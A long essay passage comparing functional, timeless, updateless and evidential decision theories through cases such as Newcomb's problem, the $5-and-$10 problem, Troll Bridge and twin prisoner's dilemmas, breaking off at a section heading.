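Soares and Fallenstein first try a version of updateless decision theory that uses the same kind of graph as TDT. The graph has a node for the agent's algorithm, and its arrows represent logical as well as causal connections.

They test it on a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. The opponent does what the agent does 80% of the time and the opposite 20% of the time. The graph should have an arrow from the agent's algorithm to the opponent's act, along with a random variable that sometimes reverses the act. With that graph, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4, so the agent cooperates. Without the arrow, defecting is worth exactly 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent's chance of cooperating,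 so the agent defects.

So the answer depends on the arrow, and Soares and Fallenstein have no method for deciding where arrows go. Even an exact copy might be hard to recognise if its code were in another programming language or deliberately scrambled. Finding all the copies would not be enough, because this opponent isn't a copy. Other programs could be correlated with the agent's algorithm without ever referring to it, as when another player acts on a rough model of her. Setting her node would presumably change what some of these programs do, but nobody has a general rule for how changing one mathematical fact affects another.

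*Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, a blog post from June 2026, raises this point again. It calls FDT wildly underspecified and questions whether there is any fact about how other functions would differ in the impossible world where the agent's own function was different.

### Searching for proofs

Soares and Fallenstein's second attempt does without a graph. They describe the agent's environment as a program that contains the agent and computes the outcome. If the agent can prove what outcome follows from each of her possible outputs, the proofs will take account of every copy of her, however well hidden. The procedure goes through the outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome o and each act a, it looks for a proof, from the standard axioms of arithmetic, of

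if the agent's output is a, then the outcome is o.

The agent searches for a proof that some act yields a given payoff, starting with the highest payoff. It returns the first act for which it finds such a proof, or a default act if it finds none. Against an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, it finds no proof that either act yields a payoff of 3, then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates.

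No real computer could run this procedure, because it would have to determine whether a proof exists even when the search for one would never end. Soares and Fallenstein accept this because they want a definition of the best act, not a practical program. They are more concerned that the procedure only works when an act provably leads to a particular outcome. Such a proof may not exist if the world has any randomness, or if other agents are searching for proofs about what this agent will do.

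*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014), a longer version of the paper, adds a game in which being good at prediction is a handicap. A human and an agent of this kind each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The human can't predict the agent but has heard that it is an excellent predictor, so she writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1, which is the best it can do.

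### Five dollars or ten

A more basic problem is that an agent needs a different "if" from the one in logic. In logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so when an agent doesn't take an act, "if I take this act, then Q" is true whatever Q is. Relying on such statements can lead a program to make a bad choice.

Suppose a program can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own code, and it knows that it will get whichever bill it takes. It spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form

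if I take the $5, I get x, and if I take the $10, I get y.

The agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof of a statement of the form "if I take the $5, I get $x, and if I take the $10, I get $y," with x greater than y. Otherwise it takes the $10. The statement S, "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0," poses a problem for this seemingly sensible design.

1. Suppose the program finds a proof of S.
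2. Since 5 is greater than 0, it takes the $5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
4. It does not take the $10, so the second half of S is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.
5. So if the program finds a proof of S, S is true.

By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, a system of axioms that can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" can also prove the statement. The program can carry out the five steps above from its own axioms, so S has a proof. If the program searches for long enough, it finds that proof and takes the $5.

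The program's logic is valid, its axioms are consistent, and S is true. But S is true only because the program acts on it, which is why people call such a proof *spurious*. The program was supposed to work out what it would get if it took the $10. The answer is $10, but "if I take the $10, I get $0" was also true and led the program not to take it.

Soares and Fallenstein's procedure would take the $10. It first searches for an action that it can prove yields $10, and taking the $10 bill is one. It would go wrong only if it found a proof that taking the $5 bill yields $10. It would then take the $5 bill and get $5, making the proved statement false, which can't happen if the axioms are sound. Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with the general argument that this search order keeps a program from being misled about its own options.

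The protection disappears when the procedure evaluates some other program. Suppose the acts High, Med and Low lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and we want the best act for a program that always outputs Low. We can prove that this program does not output Med, so we can also prove that if it outputs Med, the outcome is worth 3. If the procedure considers Med before High, it identifies Med as the best act. We could exclude this program on the grounds that it has no more options than a rock with "Low" written on it, but Soares and Fallenstein wanted a definition of the best act for any agent, and they don't know how complicated a program has to be to count as one. They doubt that logical implication is the right way to formalise what would happen.

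### When two processes run the same algorithm

These attempts assume there is a fact about which things in the world carry out the agent's algorithm, which MacAskill denies. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means the same thing abroad, the foreign calculator computes the negative of every answer, and the two run different algorithms. If a number without a sign is negative abroad, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks there are just two physical processes, and the algorithm each one runs depends on how we choose to read it.

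One commenter on MacAskill's essay replies that it doesn't matter, because the calculators match under a simple translation. If the agent thinks "two boxes" and a French simulation of her outputs "deux boîtes", she should suppose that both change together, and the payoffs show which translation is relevant. This seems a good answer for calculators, but if we allow any translation, however contrived, many physical processes run many algorithms at once. In MacAskill's example, part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's algorithm under some translation, and she would then have to suppose a different economy whenever she supposed a different choice.

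Abram Demski agrees that a successful account must avoid this consequence, and he calls it one of the main obstacles to finding one. He adds that he already needs facts about which computations are going on, because he thinks whether an organism is suffering depends on them. That will reassure only people who share his view of the mind.

MacAskill also objects that most predictors would not run the agent's algorithm. A predictor might instead go by nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both. FDT then seems to recommend taking both boxes, as TDT does when the predictor goes by home towns. MacAskill thinks this undermines FDT, because the appeal of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor worked. Demski is happy to take both boxes in some of these cases. He also thinks the dependence might be partial. If one Scot in ten grew up with a fairy tale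 that helps explain the agent's own choice, supposing that the agent chose differently might mean supposing that those Scots did too. This would probably not be enough to change the forecast.

Demski's willingness to two-box seems right to me only in the sense that FDT's supporters have to accept it to be consistent. If they require a logical connection in order to one-box, they can't one-box without one.

 

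MacAskill has a related worry about small changes in the predictor's method. Suppose a brain lesion both inclines people to take one box and, by some mechanical process, puts money in box B. This is like the gum case, so FDT recommends taking both boxes. Now suppose another person looks at the lesion, infers what the agent will do, and puts the money in herself. If FDT now recommends one box, it is hard to see why sending the same influence through a person should matter so much. And in a long series of cases where the mechanism gradually becomes more like a predictor, a tiny physical change would at some point alter what it is rational to do.

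Several commenters reply that every decision theory has such jumps. For example, a traveller who prefers the cheaper of two similar hotels will switch at some point if that hotel raises its price a cent at a time. A commenter from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute adds that someone who merely looks at a lesion is not modelling the agent's decision. The lesion comes before the decision in both versions, so FDT recommends two boxes in both.

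The hotel reply only partly succeeds. When the traveller switches, the two hotels are almost equally good, so little is at stake. In MacAskill's series, though, the value of taking one box might jump by nearly a million dollars if running the same algorithm is all or nothing. FDT's defenders can remove the jump by letting the agent become gradually more confident that the mechanism is running her algorithm. But that assumes there is a fact for her to be confident about, and the calculator example was meant to cast doubt on that assumption.

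Soares makes the requirement easier to meet by distinguishing a person from the decision algorithm she follows, which is much smaller. A predictor might have no idea what she would draw and still work out that she will take one box. Two people may also face a game in which cooperating is best for both, but only if both do it. Each does the same short calculation and reaches the same answer. In Soares's view, the calculation they share controls them both, though neither person controls the other. Sharing that calculation would not help them draw matching pictures, because a drawing depends on much more of the person.

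On this view a predictor doesn't have to simulate the whole agent, so FDT applies to many more realistic predictors. Soares accepts that someone who is still torn over Newcomb's problem draws on much more of herself in deciding, so a predictor would have to know much more about her. His distinction doesn't help with the predictor who relies on nationality, because that predictor doesn't work through any part of the decision.

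### Supposing away what the agent can see

If facts can depend on an agent's output, she may already have observed some of them. *Operationalizing FDT*, a 2026 online post, points out that this never happens in CDT, where everything that depends on an act lies in the future. The traveller who pays her driver for rescuing her from the desert has to set aside the fact that she is already in the city. The post therefore defines a logical version of "do" in which the agent forgets the values of everything that depends on her output before she supposes a different output.

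MacAskill's best-known counterexample shows how hard this can be to accept. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her and put the bomb in the left box only if the simulation took the right one. The predictor made one mistake in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note predicting that she would take the right box. She is alone in the universe, so her choice can't affect her reputation. According to MacAskill, under FDT she should take the left box, because if her algorithm's output were "left", there would have been no bomb.

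He thinks any acceptable theory should satisfy a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*, under which an agent who is certain what each act will bring should choose the one that brings the most. Demski answers that we should judge her choice by the probabilities that held before the prediction. Someone disposed to take the left box saves $100 in all but one case in a trillion trillion, which is a good bet before the prediction unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. To Demski, objecting that she burns in the remaining case is like criticising a good bet because it lost. But unlike a gambler who has already lost, this agent can still pay $100 to avoid burning.

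Another commenter notices that the story doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left box, it was responding to a different input from the real agent, who sees a bomb. She can then conclude that the predictor has made a mistake, and she can take the right box without affecting the forecast. If the simulated agent also saw a bomb, the two outputs must match. The real agent's life therefore depends on the answer to Schwarz's question about what stays fixed.

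Schwarz describes a man deciding whether to have children. The man knows having them would make him miserable, but he would rather exist miserably than not exist. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he would probably never have been born, so FDT recommends having them. Agents who follow causal decision theory in his position stay childless and are happier. One reader replied that if every father in the line faces the same problem and is sure to decide alike, the case leads to an endless regress. Schwarz answered that he meant only that the father probably made the same choice.

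*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) takes a more sympathetic view of such cases. It grants that FDT's definitions may have problems but suggests that well-defined variants can achieve its aims. When a predictor forecasts what an agent would do in a situation that may never arise, the problem becomes partly a game between them. A policy that is good in the game as a whole can then look irrational in an unlikely branch of it.

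### Conditioning on logical facts

An evidential theorist can avoid impossible suppositions, such as that arithmetic is different. Before the agent has worked out what she will do, she is uncertain about her output, just as the observer of the two calculators was uncertain about their product. She can therefore use ordinary conditional probabilities, such as P(o | A = a), where A is her algorithm's output and o is an outcome. If she expects a simulation of her to give the same output as she does, box B is more likely to be full given that her output is "one box".

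Standard probability theory requires certainty about every logical truth, so she needs another source for these numbers. The best-developed one is a *logical inductor*, a procedure that assigns a probability to every sentence in a formal language and revises these probabilities day by day as it computes more. Its definition treats the probabilities as prices, so a sentence with a probability of 30% costs 30 cents and pays $1 if it is true. The procedure is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits at these prices while risking only a limited amount. For example, a logical inductor might give each possible value of a distant digit of π a probability of about 10% until it has had time to compute the digit. If two programs always give the same output, a trader could profit from prices set as if the outputs were unrelated, so the inductor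 comes to assign a high probability to a match before it can prove one.

Logical inductors partly address the objection that an agent can't have coherent probabilities about an impossible output, since they can assign probabilities to sentences that are false but not yet refuted. However, Demski says researchers have so far obtained only evidential conditionals from them, which behave like FDT in some problems but not all.

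As with physical acts, these probabilities are undefined when P(A = a) is zero. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an accurate enough description of a deterministic world gives probability zero to every act except the one the agent will perform. Schwarz doubts that this is fatal, since philosophers and mathematicians have long argued that probabilities conditional on an event of probability zero can make sense. For instance, a meteorite that lands at a random point on the globe has zero chance of landing exactly on the equator, but given that it does, the chance that it lands in the western hemisphere is surely one half. However, a meteorite can land on the equator, whereas a false output is impossible. The usual way to extend conditional probability to contradictions gives every outcome probability 1, which brings back the problem that anything follows from a falsehood.

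Keeping the probability slightly above zero is not enough either. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent who is almost certain to perform a bad act and will perform the best one only if cosmic rays strike her circuits. Given that she performs the best act, she has probably been damaged and would pay a large sum to be reset, so the act looks bad even though nothing is wrong with it. An agent who sometimes acts at random keeps her probabilities above zero, but her random acts may also be poor evidence of what would happen if she chose them deliberately.

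The $5 and $10 problem can return here too. Suppose a program believes that it would probably get nothing if it took the $10, so it takes the $5 every time it faces the choice. A trader who disagreed could bet on what happens given that the program takes the $10, but the bet is called off whenever it takes the $5. Nobody wins or loses money on the mistaken estimate, so nothing corrects it.

### Measuring dependence between logical facts

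*Operationalizing FDT* tries to define logical dependence through patterns of independence, much as some evidential theorists define causation. In Newcomb's problem, the fact that the agent's algorithm takes one box seems to explain why the predictor put in the million, and not the other way round. The post proposes to find the direction of such dependence by checking which logical facts are independent of each other, given other facts. Several dependence graphs can fit the same pattern, but the author expects that when a graph includes enough facts, some pattern will usually rule out the wrong graphs.

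The simplest proposal is to take the probabilities from the agent's learned model of the world, as long as the model covers logical facts. But a fact she already knows has a probability near 1 whatever else is true, so it no longer shows any correlation with anything. She would have to forget the fact but remember how it connects to others. The post suggests returning to an earlier state of the model or erasing particular arguments from it, but states that it has no specific method.

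With a logical inductor, she could use the probabilities from an earlier day. This is more exact, but someone still has to choose the day. Probabilities from a very early day may not yet reflect any connection between the predictor's program and hers, while those from a late day may already reflect what both programs do.

The remaining proposal needs no forgetting. It starts from the *Kolmogorov complexity* K(X) of a string of symbols X, which is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The *algorithmic mutual information* of two strings is

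K(X) + K(Y) − K(X, Y),

or how much length we save by printing them together. Two copies of the same million random digits have a great deal of it, because a program that prints one copy needs only a few more symbols to print the other. The post applies the same idea to proofs. Two facts are dependent if the shortest proof of both together is shorter than the shortest proofs of each added together. A proof of what the calculator in Mongolia will show and a proof of what the one on Neptune will show both include the multiplication, so a joint proof needs to do it only once. Since agents usually become confident of things without proving them, the post would replace proofs with *heuristic arguments*, which give good but inconclusive reasons for a claim.

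The measure's main advantage is that it works even for an agent who already knows all the facts. However, a reader of the post asked how it could detect negative dependence, since having a proof of one fact never makes another harder to prove. A predictor who always did the opposite of what the agent did would share as much reasoning with her as one who always matched her. The measure would show a connection in both cases, but the agent also needs to know what the predictor would have done if her output had been different. The measure is symmetrical, so any arrows in a graph of these dependencies have to come from comparing three or more facts. The post's author would still want to check that the resulting graphs agree with intuition.

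In the full procedure in *Operationalizing FDT*, the agent guesses the graph intuitively, tests the guess against the patterns of independence, and revises it until it fits them. The post acknowledges that a proper formalisation would not rely on an intuitive guess. The agent then forgets what she knows about everything downstream of her output and conditions on each output in turn. The author is undecided about whether she should also cut the arrows into her output, as Yudkowsky does. If she leaves them in place, she is following a version of evidential decision theory.

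## Whether conditioning on the output turns evidential into timeless decision theory

An evidential agent can condition on the output of her computation instead of on her physical act. With C for the computation node and s for everything she knows, including her own starting state, her rule is then:

Logical EDT: choose the output a with the highest Σ P(o | C = a, s) × U(o)

The value of C is a logical fact, so the agent's probabilities have to cover logical facts as well as physical ones. Logical EDT conditions on C = a, whereas TDT intervenes with do(C = a). If intervening always gave the same answer as conditioning, the two would be the same theory in different notation.

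### An "evidential" timeless theory

The idea is as old as TDT. In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai describes a program S that receives an input X, containing all its memories and observations, and must return an output. For each possible output Y, S works out what would follow if it returned Y on X. Any other program that calls S or a logically equivalent subroutine on X would also receive Y. Dai treats the physical universe as another program that runs S, so the consequences include physical ones. S then returns the output with the highest expected utility.

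TDT uses a causal graph, while Dai's design gets its probabilities from a "mathematical intuition" that it leaves unspecified. Dai said in a comment that he would take a statement about S's outputs as a provisional axiom and recompute all the probabilities. Since this treats the output like a newly learned fact, he suggested that his version was an "evidential" TDT and Yudkowsky's a "causal" one, and he asked what the causal version gained from its added complexity. One reply was that causal graphs let an agent screen off the causes of her decision. Another was that the difference might disappear if an agent conditioned on everything that went into her decision and, as in Dai's design, didn't update on observations.

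Yudkowsky cut the arrows into the node to avoid the mistake of Drescher's agent, who infers that option 6 must be worth at least 7 if she takes it. In the discussion below *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, Dai answers that his program can't make this mistake. It supposes that S returns 6, calculates a payoff of 6 from its description of the world, and drops the supposition before it considers option 7. Yudkowsky replies that the supposition still needs limits. If the agent forgot her choice and a reliable source told her that she had taken option 6, she would conclude that option 6 had looked best to her, but she mustn't draw that conclusion while deciding. He compares this to two claims about the Kennedy assassination: if Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did, but if Oswald hadn't shot him, probably nobody would have.

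Dai's answer works as long as the payoffs are certain. Someone who is sure that option 6 is worth 6 stays sure whatever she conditions on, so supposing that she takes it can be evidence only of a mistake in her reasoning. If she is unsure of the payoffs, though, her output may be evidence about them, because it reflects calculations that she hasn't finished. Dai still prefers conditioning because he finds it simpler and knows of no compelling argument for causal graphs here, though he accepts that the evidential version has unsolved problems.

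Someone later asked online whether ordinary EDT, logical EDT and a "logical CDT" with arrows between logical facts differ. Ordinary EDT may already be logical EDT. Suppose we train a program to predict what happens after people's choices. If a logical fact influenced those choices, the program will update its probability for that fact when it conditions on a choice, because its training doesn't separate logical facts from physical ones. Building an evidential agent that ignored logical facts would take extra work.

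Conditioning on an act still differs from conditioning on the conclusion behind it. Suppose an agent follows her conclusion 99% of the time and otherwise acts on impulse, and that a gene influences her impulses. Her act is then slight evidence of the gene even if her conclusion is not. The person who raised the question thinks the agent should regard herself as deciding her conclusion, not her final act. If she does, she no longer needs the tickle defence's vulnerable premise about slips.

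### When the two calculations agree

We can find out when the "do" matters by writing both expected utilities as sums over whatever might influence the output. Let h stand for one possible state of those influences, and let V(h, a) be the expected utility when the influences are in state h and the output is a. Then:

Logical EDT: Σ P(h | C = a, s) × V(h, a)

TDT: Σ P(h | s) × V(h, a)

Yudkowsky writes the gum case in the same form, with the gene as h. Both sums contain the same V(h, a), because once we fix everything that influences the node, learning its value and setting it have the same implications for what comes after. The sums differ only in the weights, because a logical evidential agent revises the probabilities she assigns to h when she supposes a different output, while a timeless agent doesn't.

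The two therefore agree if these conditions hold:

- **No hidden correlation.** Given what the agent knows, her output carries no information about its own causes, so P(h | C = a, s) = P(h | s) for every output a.
- **No observed effects.** Nothing that the agent knows is an effect of her output.

The sums above assume that the agent has observed no effects of her decision. The case of the traveller rescued from the desert shows why they need this assumption. An evidential agent conditions on already being in the city, so she keeps her $100, while a timeless agent pays the driver. They disagree even if the traveller knows everything about the causes of her decision, because being in the city is an effect of that decision.

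Agents can also make the same choice when the conditions fail slightly, as long as the weights are close enough that the same output is still best.

### What the predictor knows and the agent does not

The condition about hidden correlation helps evidential theorists with the dilemma about self-knowledge. Eells argued that an agent who knows her own beliefs and desires learns nothing about a gene or the contents of box B from her choice, so she should chew gum and take both boxes. The conclusion about the boxes does not follow while she is still deliberating, because she knows only the inputs to her computation, while a predictor who has run it also knows the output.

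Suppose the gene can affect her computation only by making her crave gum, and she has noticed the craving. Her chance of having the gene is then the same whether she supposes that her output is "chew" or "abstain", so she chews.

Suppose she now faces a predictor who runs her computation with probability 98% and otherwise tosses a coin. Even if she knows all her beliefs and desires, box B is almost certainly full given the output "one box" and almost certainly empty given "two boxes", so she takes one box. Knowing her inputs makes the gene irrelevant to her choice, because the gene affects those inputs. The prediction is still relevant because it depends on her output.

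Yudkowsky asked why anyone should use the tickle defence in the gum case but not in Newcomb's problem. On this account the agent uses it in both, and it removes only the correlations that run through her inputs. Her answer also no longer depends on how the stakes happen to be set. If the transparent box held $20,000, two-boxing would be worth $30,000, but she would still take one box.

Huttegger's agent two-boxed because, as she reflected, her act gradually stopped providing information about the prediction. Here, the information she lacks is the result of her reflection, which she can't have until she finishes.

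This solution depends on how the predictor works. Suppose he has only a questionnaire about her desires and applies a fixed formula to her answers, without reproducing her reasoning. If she remembers her answers and knows the formula, she can work out the prediction. Her output then gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so she takes both boxes. A timeless agent does the same, because the prediction does not depend on her own output.

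A reader of *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* objected that a gene might merely strengthen a desire that everyone has, so someone who examines her own desire may have no idea whether it is strong enough to suggest the gene. She doesn't need to know that. If the gene affects her output only through the strength of the desire, and she has taken that strength into account, her chance of having the gene is the same whichever output she supposes. The objection is more serious if she can feel the desire but can't measure it, because her output is then evidence of how strong the desire was.

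She also has to condition on the output of a particular computation. In Yudkowsky's gum story, Louie may not know whether he is running computation X, which people with the gene use, or computation E, which always returns "abstain". Suppose he thinks he is equally likely to be running either, and that X is equally likely to return either answer. If he conditions on what X returns, his chance of having the gene stays at 50%, as in Yudkowsky's calculation, so he prefers that X return "chew".

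If he conditions instead on "the computation I carry out returns 'chew'", he can infer that he isn't running E and therefore has the gene, so his risk is 89%. If he conditions on it returning "abstain", his chance of having the gene falls to one in three and his risk to about 40%, so he gives up gum. An agent who doesn't know which computation they are running can therefore make the original evidential mistake even when conditioning on an output.

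### A hidden fact that makes them differ

Suppose an agent loses 100 if a certain fact is true, whatever she does, and gains 10 if she chews gum. She can't observe the fact, and its prior probability is 50%. Even given everything she knows about herself, the probability that it is true is 80% if her output is "chew" and 20% if it is "abstain".

| | Chew | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Logical EDT | 10 − 0.8 × 100 = −70 | −0.2 × 100 = −20 |
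| TDT | 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −40 | −0.5 × 100 = −50 |

The logical evidential agent abstains and the timeless agent chews, although both consider outputs and have the same information. The gap between the two conditional probabilities is 60 percentage points, and the logical evidential agent would also chew if it were less than 10.

Most people will side with the timeless agent, since abstaining can't make the hidden fact false. But Yudkowsky's complaint about CDT also applies to her calculation. He says that a causal agent who smokes in the smoking version of the gum case makes the right decision by a faulty calculation, because someone who decides to smoke has a higher than average chance of cancer. The timeless agent's figure of −40 is faulty in the same way, because agents whose output is "chew" average −70.

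Yudkowsky can reply that his theory doesn't cover her, because she can't observe everything that goes into her decision. But if he excludes the case, he can't also count it as a success for TDT.

The example's figures are also hard to sustain. They imply that the agent returns "chew" half the time, because 80% and 20% average to 50% only if she does. But an agent who follows logical EDT and knows the figures returns "abstain" whether the hidden fact is true or false, so her output is independent of it. The correlation can hold only if the fact changes something in her calculation that she can't see, such as how much she enjoys gum. This was the case for Demski's robots, which didn't know their own tastes.

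### Could the hidden fact be a logical one?

An agent with perfect knowledge of her inputs would have no such trouble with physical facts, since they can affect a working computation only through its inputs. But she might still not know all the logical facts. The observer of the two calculators knew everything about their circuits but not what they would show, because that depended on arithmetic. A logical fact that the agent hasn't worked out could perhaps influence both her output and something else she cares about.

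The person who asked whether logical EDT differs from logical CDT tried to construct such a case and failed. In the attempt, a law of physics affects both whether the agent chews gum and how many planets the universe contains. The unknown logical fact is how much probability the Solomonoff prior, which favours hypotheses that a short computer program can express, assigns to the law. But the law could affect her decision only by shaping her species' evolution, and so her tastes and impulses. She already knows these, so she learns nothing more about the law or the planets from her output.

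The failure may reflect a general difficulty. A logical fact usually affects someone's deliberation because she works it out while deliberating, and she can then condition on it. A better candidate would be a fact that affects her reasoning but that she can't establish by reasoning.

Abram Demski describes a problem with such a fact in *Troll Bridge*, and credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent can cross a bridge, which is worth 10, or wade through a stream, which is worth 0. She follows EDT and gives probability zero to anything she can refute. To keep her conditional probabilities defined, she also follows a "chicken rule", under which she immediately performs any act she is certain she won't perform. A troll will blow up the bridge, an outcome worth −10, if and only if she crosses because of this rule, which counts as a bad reason.

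If her logic is consistent, the rule never comes into play, because a proof that she won't cross would make her cross and so prove something false. It seems that she could safely cross. But she can reason as follows:

1. Suppose it is provable that if she crosses, the bridge blows up.
2. She then expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading, so expected utility gives her no reason to cross.
3. If she crosses anyway, it must be because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge.
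4. So if it is provable that crossing leads to an explosion, crossing does lead to an explosion.

She can then use Löb's theorem, which also produced the spurious proof about the $5 bill, to prove that crossing leads to an explosion, so she wades through the stream instead. She would do this however confident she was in her own logic, and Demski notes that she would still refuse to cross if she lost only a millionth of a unit in the explosion.

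He calls the problem "the real smoking lesion". The inconsistency of her logic corresponds to the gene, since it would both make her cross and cause the explosion. A timeless agent could treat the inconsistency as a cause of her output and hold its probability fixed. If she assigned it probability p, crossing would be worth 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 10 − 20p, and she would cross whenever p was below 50%.

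One reader thought the evidential agent's reasoning was sane. On this view, if she crosses, she must have convinced herself that her logic is consistent. A consistent logic can't prove its own consistency, so she has good reason to expect an explosion. Demski replies with an example from chess. A player considering an unusual move has to ask what it would do on the board. If she reasons instead that she would have to be insane to make it, and would therefore play the rest of the game badly, she may reject a good move. Her reasoning is circular, since the move looks insane only because she rejects it.

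Demski's reply seems right about what deliberation is for, but it does not give evidential theorists an easy repair, because dropping the chicken rule would bring back the spurious proofs it was meant to prevent. In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski defends the evidential view that what an agent expects to happen if she acts should equal her conditional expectation, but still says that evidential agents do silly things at the bridge. The bridge example shows that a logical fact can take the place of the gene, though the example requires a peculiar fact and a troll who examines people's reasons.

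### When a logical common cause seems to matter

In other cases, people may want the agent to take a logical common cause into account. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* (2022) considers two players who try to follow the same ideal decision theory. Neither has the time or computing power to follow it exactly, so each uses her own approximation. The approximations are different computations, so they need different nodes. The ideal theory's recommendation influences both, so each player's output is evidence about the other's, but neither output affects the other.

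Suppose the payoffs match those in Soares and Fallenstein's prisoner's dilemma, and the approximations give the same answer 80% of the time. A logical evidential agent then cooperates, but a timeless agent who sets only her own node defects, because she holds the other player's chance of cooperating fixed. The post concludes that the causal kind of dependence is brittle, since the slightest difference between two programs can break it.

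With these payoffs, a timeless agent would have to think it more than 50% likely that she and the other player are using the same approximation in order to cooperate, and the post argues that there are far too many possible approximations for that. One reader objected to giving the players separate nodes, arguing that people add logical nodes to a graph to get a useful model of what happens when they decide, so an agent can choose a coarser model in which one node covers both players. She would then cooperate, but her decision would depend on whether she used one node or two, and there is no accepted rule for choosing between them.

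Logical EDT gives the usual verdict both here and in the gum case. It permits chewing because the agent already knows how the gene affected her inputs, and it permits cooperating because she doesn't know what the ideal theory recommends. TDT ignores the common cause in both cases.

### Cutting arrows and forgetting observations

Conditioning on an output leaves open whether the agent should cut the arrows into it, and also whether she should forget what she has already seen of its effects. *Operationalizing FDT* combines these choices in a four-way table. With the theories added, it looks like this:

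| | Keep observed effects of the output | Forget observed effects of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the arrows into the output | A causal rule for outputs that takes all observations as given | TDT, and the post's main reading of FDT |
| Leave the arrows in place | EDT, including logical EDT | An evidential reading of FDT |

Each condition for agreement removes one of the table's distinctions. If there is no hidden correlation, cutting the arrows makes no difference, and the rows agree. If the agent has observed no effects of her output, there is nothing to forget, and the columns agree. EDT and TDT are in opposite corners, so in general they are equivalent only when both conditions hold.

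The post's author thinks that FDT belongs in the right-hand column, because the rescued traveller can't otherwise pay without having committed herself in advance, but is much less sure which row is right. Leaving the arrows in place seems more likely to support cooperation with distant agents who reason similarly, but it also makes an agent pay in a logical version of a blackmail problem where paying can't help her.

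Dai's theory doesn't quite fit the table, because its agent evaluates her output without updating on any observation, whether or not the observation is an effect of the output. *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma* describes a larger classification by Scott Garrabrant that does include it. Garrabrant distinguishes eight possible theories by whether they use conditional probabilities or causal suppositions, whether the agent decides before or after updating on what she sees, and whether we think of the agent as a physical thing or as an algorithm. Logical EDT differs from ordinary EDT only in treating the agent as an algorithm, while FDT, as the post classifies it, differs from ordinary EDT in all three respects.

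EDT and FDT also share a problem that might remove much of the difference between the columns. Suppose an experimenter puts someone to sleep and tosses a coin. He wakes her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, erasing her memory of the first waking before the second. On one view of such cases, waking up should make her think tails is twice as likely as heads. If she is an evidential agent and the experimenter offers her the same bet at each waking, she also considers that her decision settles two bets if the coin landed tails. She then bets as if tails were four times as likely as heads, because she has counted the second waking twice.

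A functional agent does the same, because her output also settles both bets. *Operationalizing FDT* finds no elegant solution and suggests that agents following either theory should never update on observations. An agent who followed this advice would have no observed physical effects to forget. The columns would still differ over logical facts she had worked out. *Operationalizing FDT* concedes that the line between working something out and reading it off a calculator is arbitrary.

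### Is the remaining difference verbal?

Some defenders of EDT doubt that much of a substantive difference remains. One reported finding no formally specified problem in which EDT and updateless decision theory differ, once we set aside problems about updating. We can also easily translate an intervention into conditioning by adding a variable for the intervention to the graph. Conditioning on that variable has the same result as intervening. The objection is that this writes CDT in EDT's notation without giving an evidential agent a reason to use the new variable for her own choice.

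The difference between outputs and acts may also be partly verbal. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, Drescher points out that a timeless agent can think of herself as one particular person instead of an abstract computation, and ask what would be true, in TDT's sense, if she performed a given act. The answer includes everything that depends on the computation behind the act, wherever that computation runs. Drescher finds this more natural when two different people share part of their reasoning, since he and Yudkowsky could run the same short calculation in a prisoner's dilemma while each cared only about his own score.

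*Operationalizing FDT* argues that a decision theory should give the right answer "for the right reason", so agreement about what to do isn't enough. A causal agent can commit to cooperating with future copies of herself before she is copied. But the author doesn't think the commitment is the real reason to cooperate, and thinks defecting would be just as foolish if the agent had forgotten to commit.

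The same test separates the two explanations for chewing gum. A logical evidential agent chews because her decision gives her no further evidence about the gene, while a timeless agent chews because her decision makes no difference to the gene, even if it is evidence about it. People who reject the naive evidential argument usually have the timeless explanation in mind, and most of them would not change their advice if the chewer couldn't fully observe her own cravings. In the approximation case, though, many people would give an evidential reason for cooperating, which is that the other player will probably do the same. The post leaves open which kind of reason is more fundamental.

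A commenter on the post objected to using examples to settle this, arguing that if reasons matter more than verdicts, we should ask what it means for a decision to have good consequences before looking at what each theory recommends. The objection is reasonable, but it is hard to see how anyone could answer that question without comparing cases. The useful cases are those in which a correlation remains after the agent has taken into account everything she knows.

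The post's author also holds that patterns of independence are the only part of causality worth caring about. If so, a logical evidential agent and a timeless agent could start from the same probabilities and draw the same graph from them. They would still disagree about the hidden fact that costs 100, because the timeless agent would cut an arrow that her own probabilities required.

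## Cases in which evidential and timeless reasoning still disagree

The hidden fact that lowers the payoff by 100 is a problem only for an evidential agent who can't see everything that goes into her decision. But even an evidential agent with perfect self-knowledge can disagree with a timeless agent if she has already seen an effect of her decision. She can see such an effect before she decides because a predictor can act on a prediction of her decision.

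### A letter about termites

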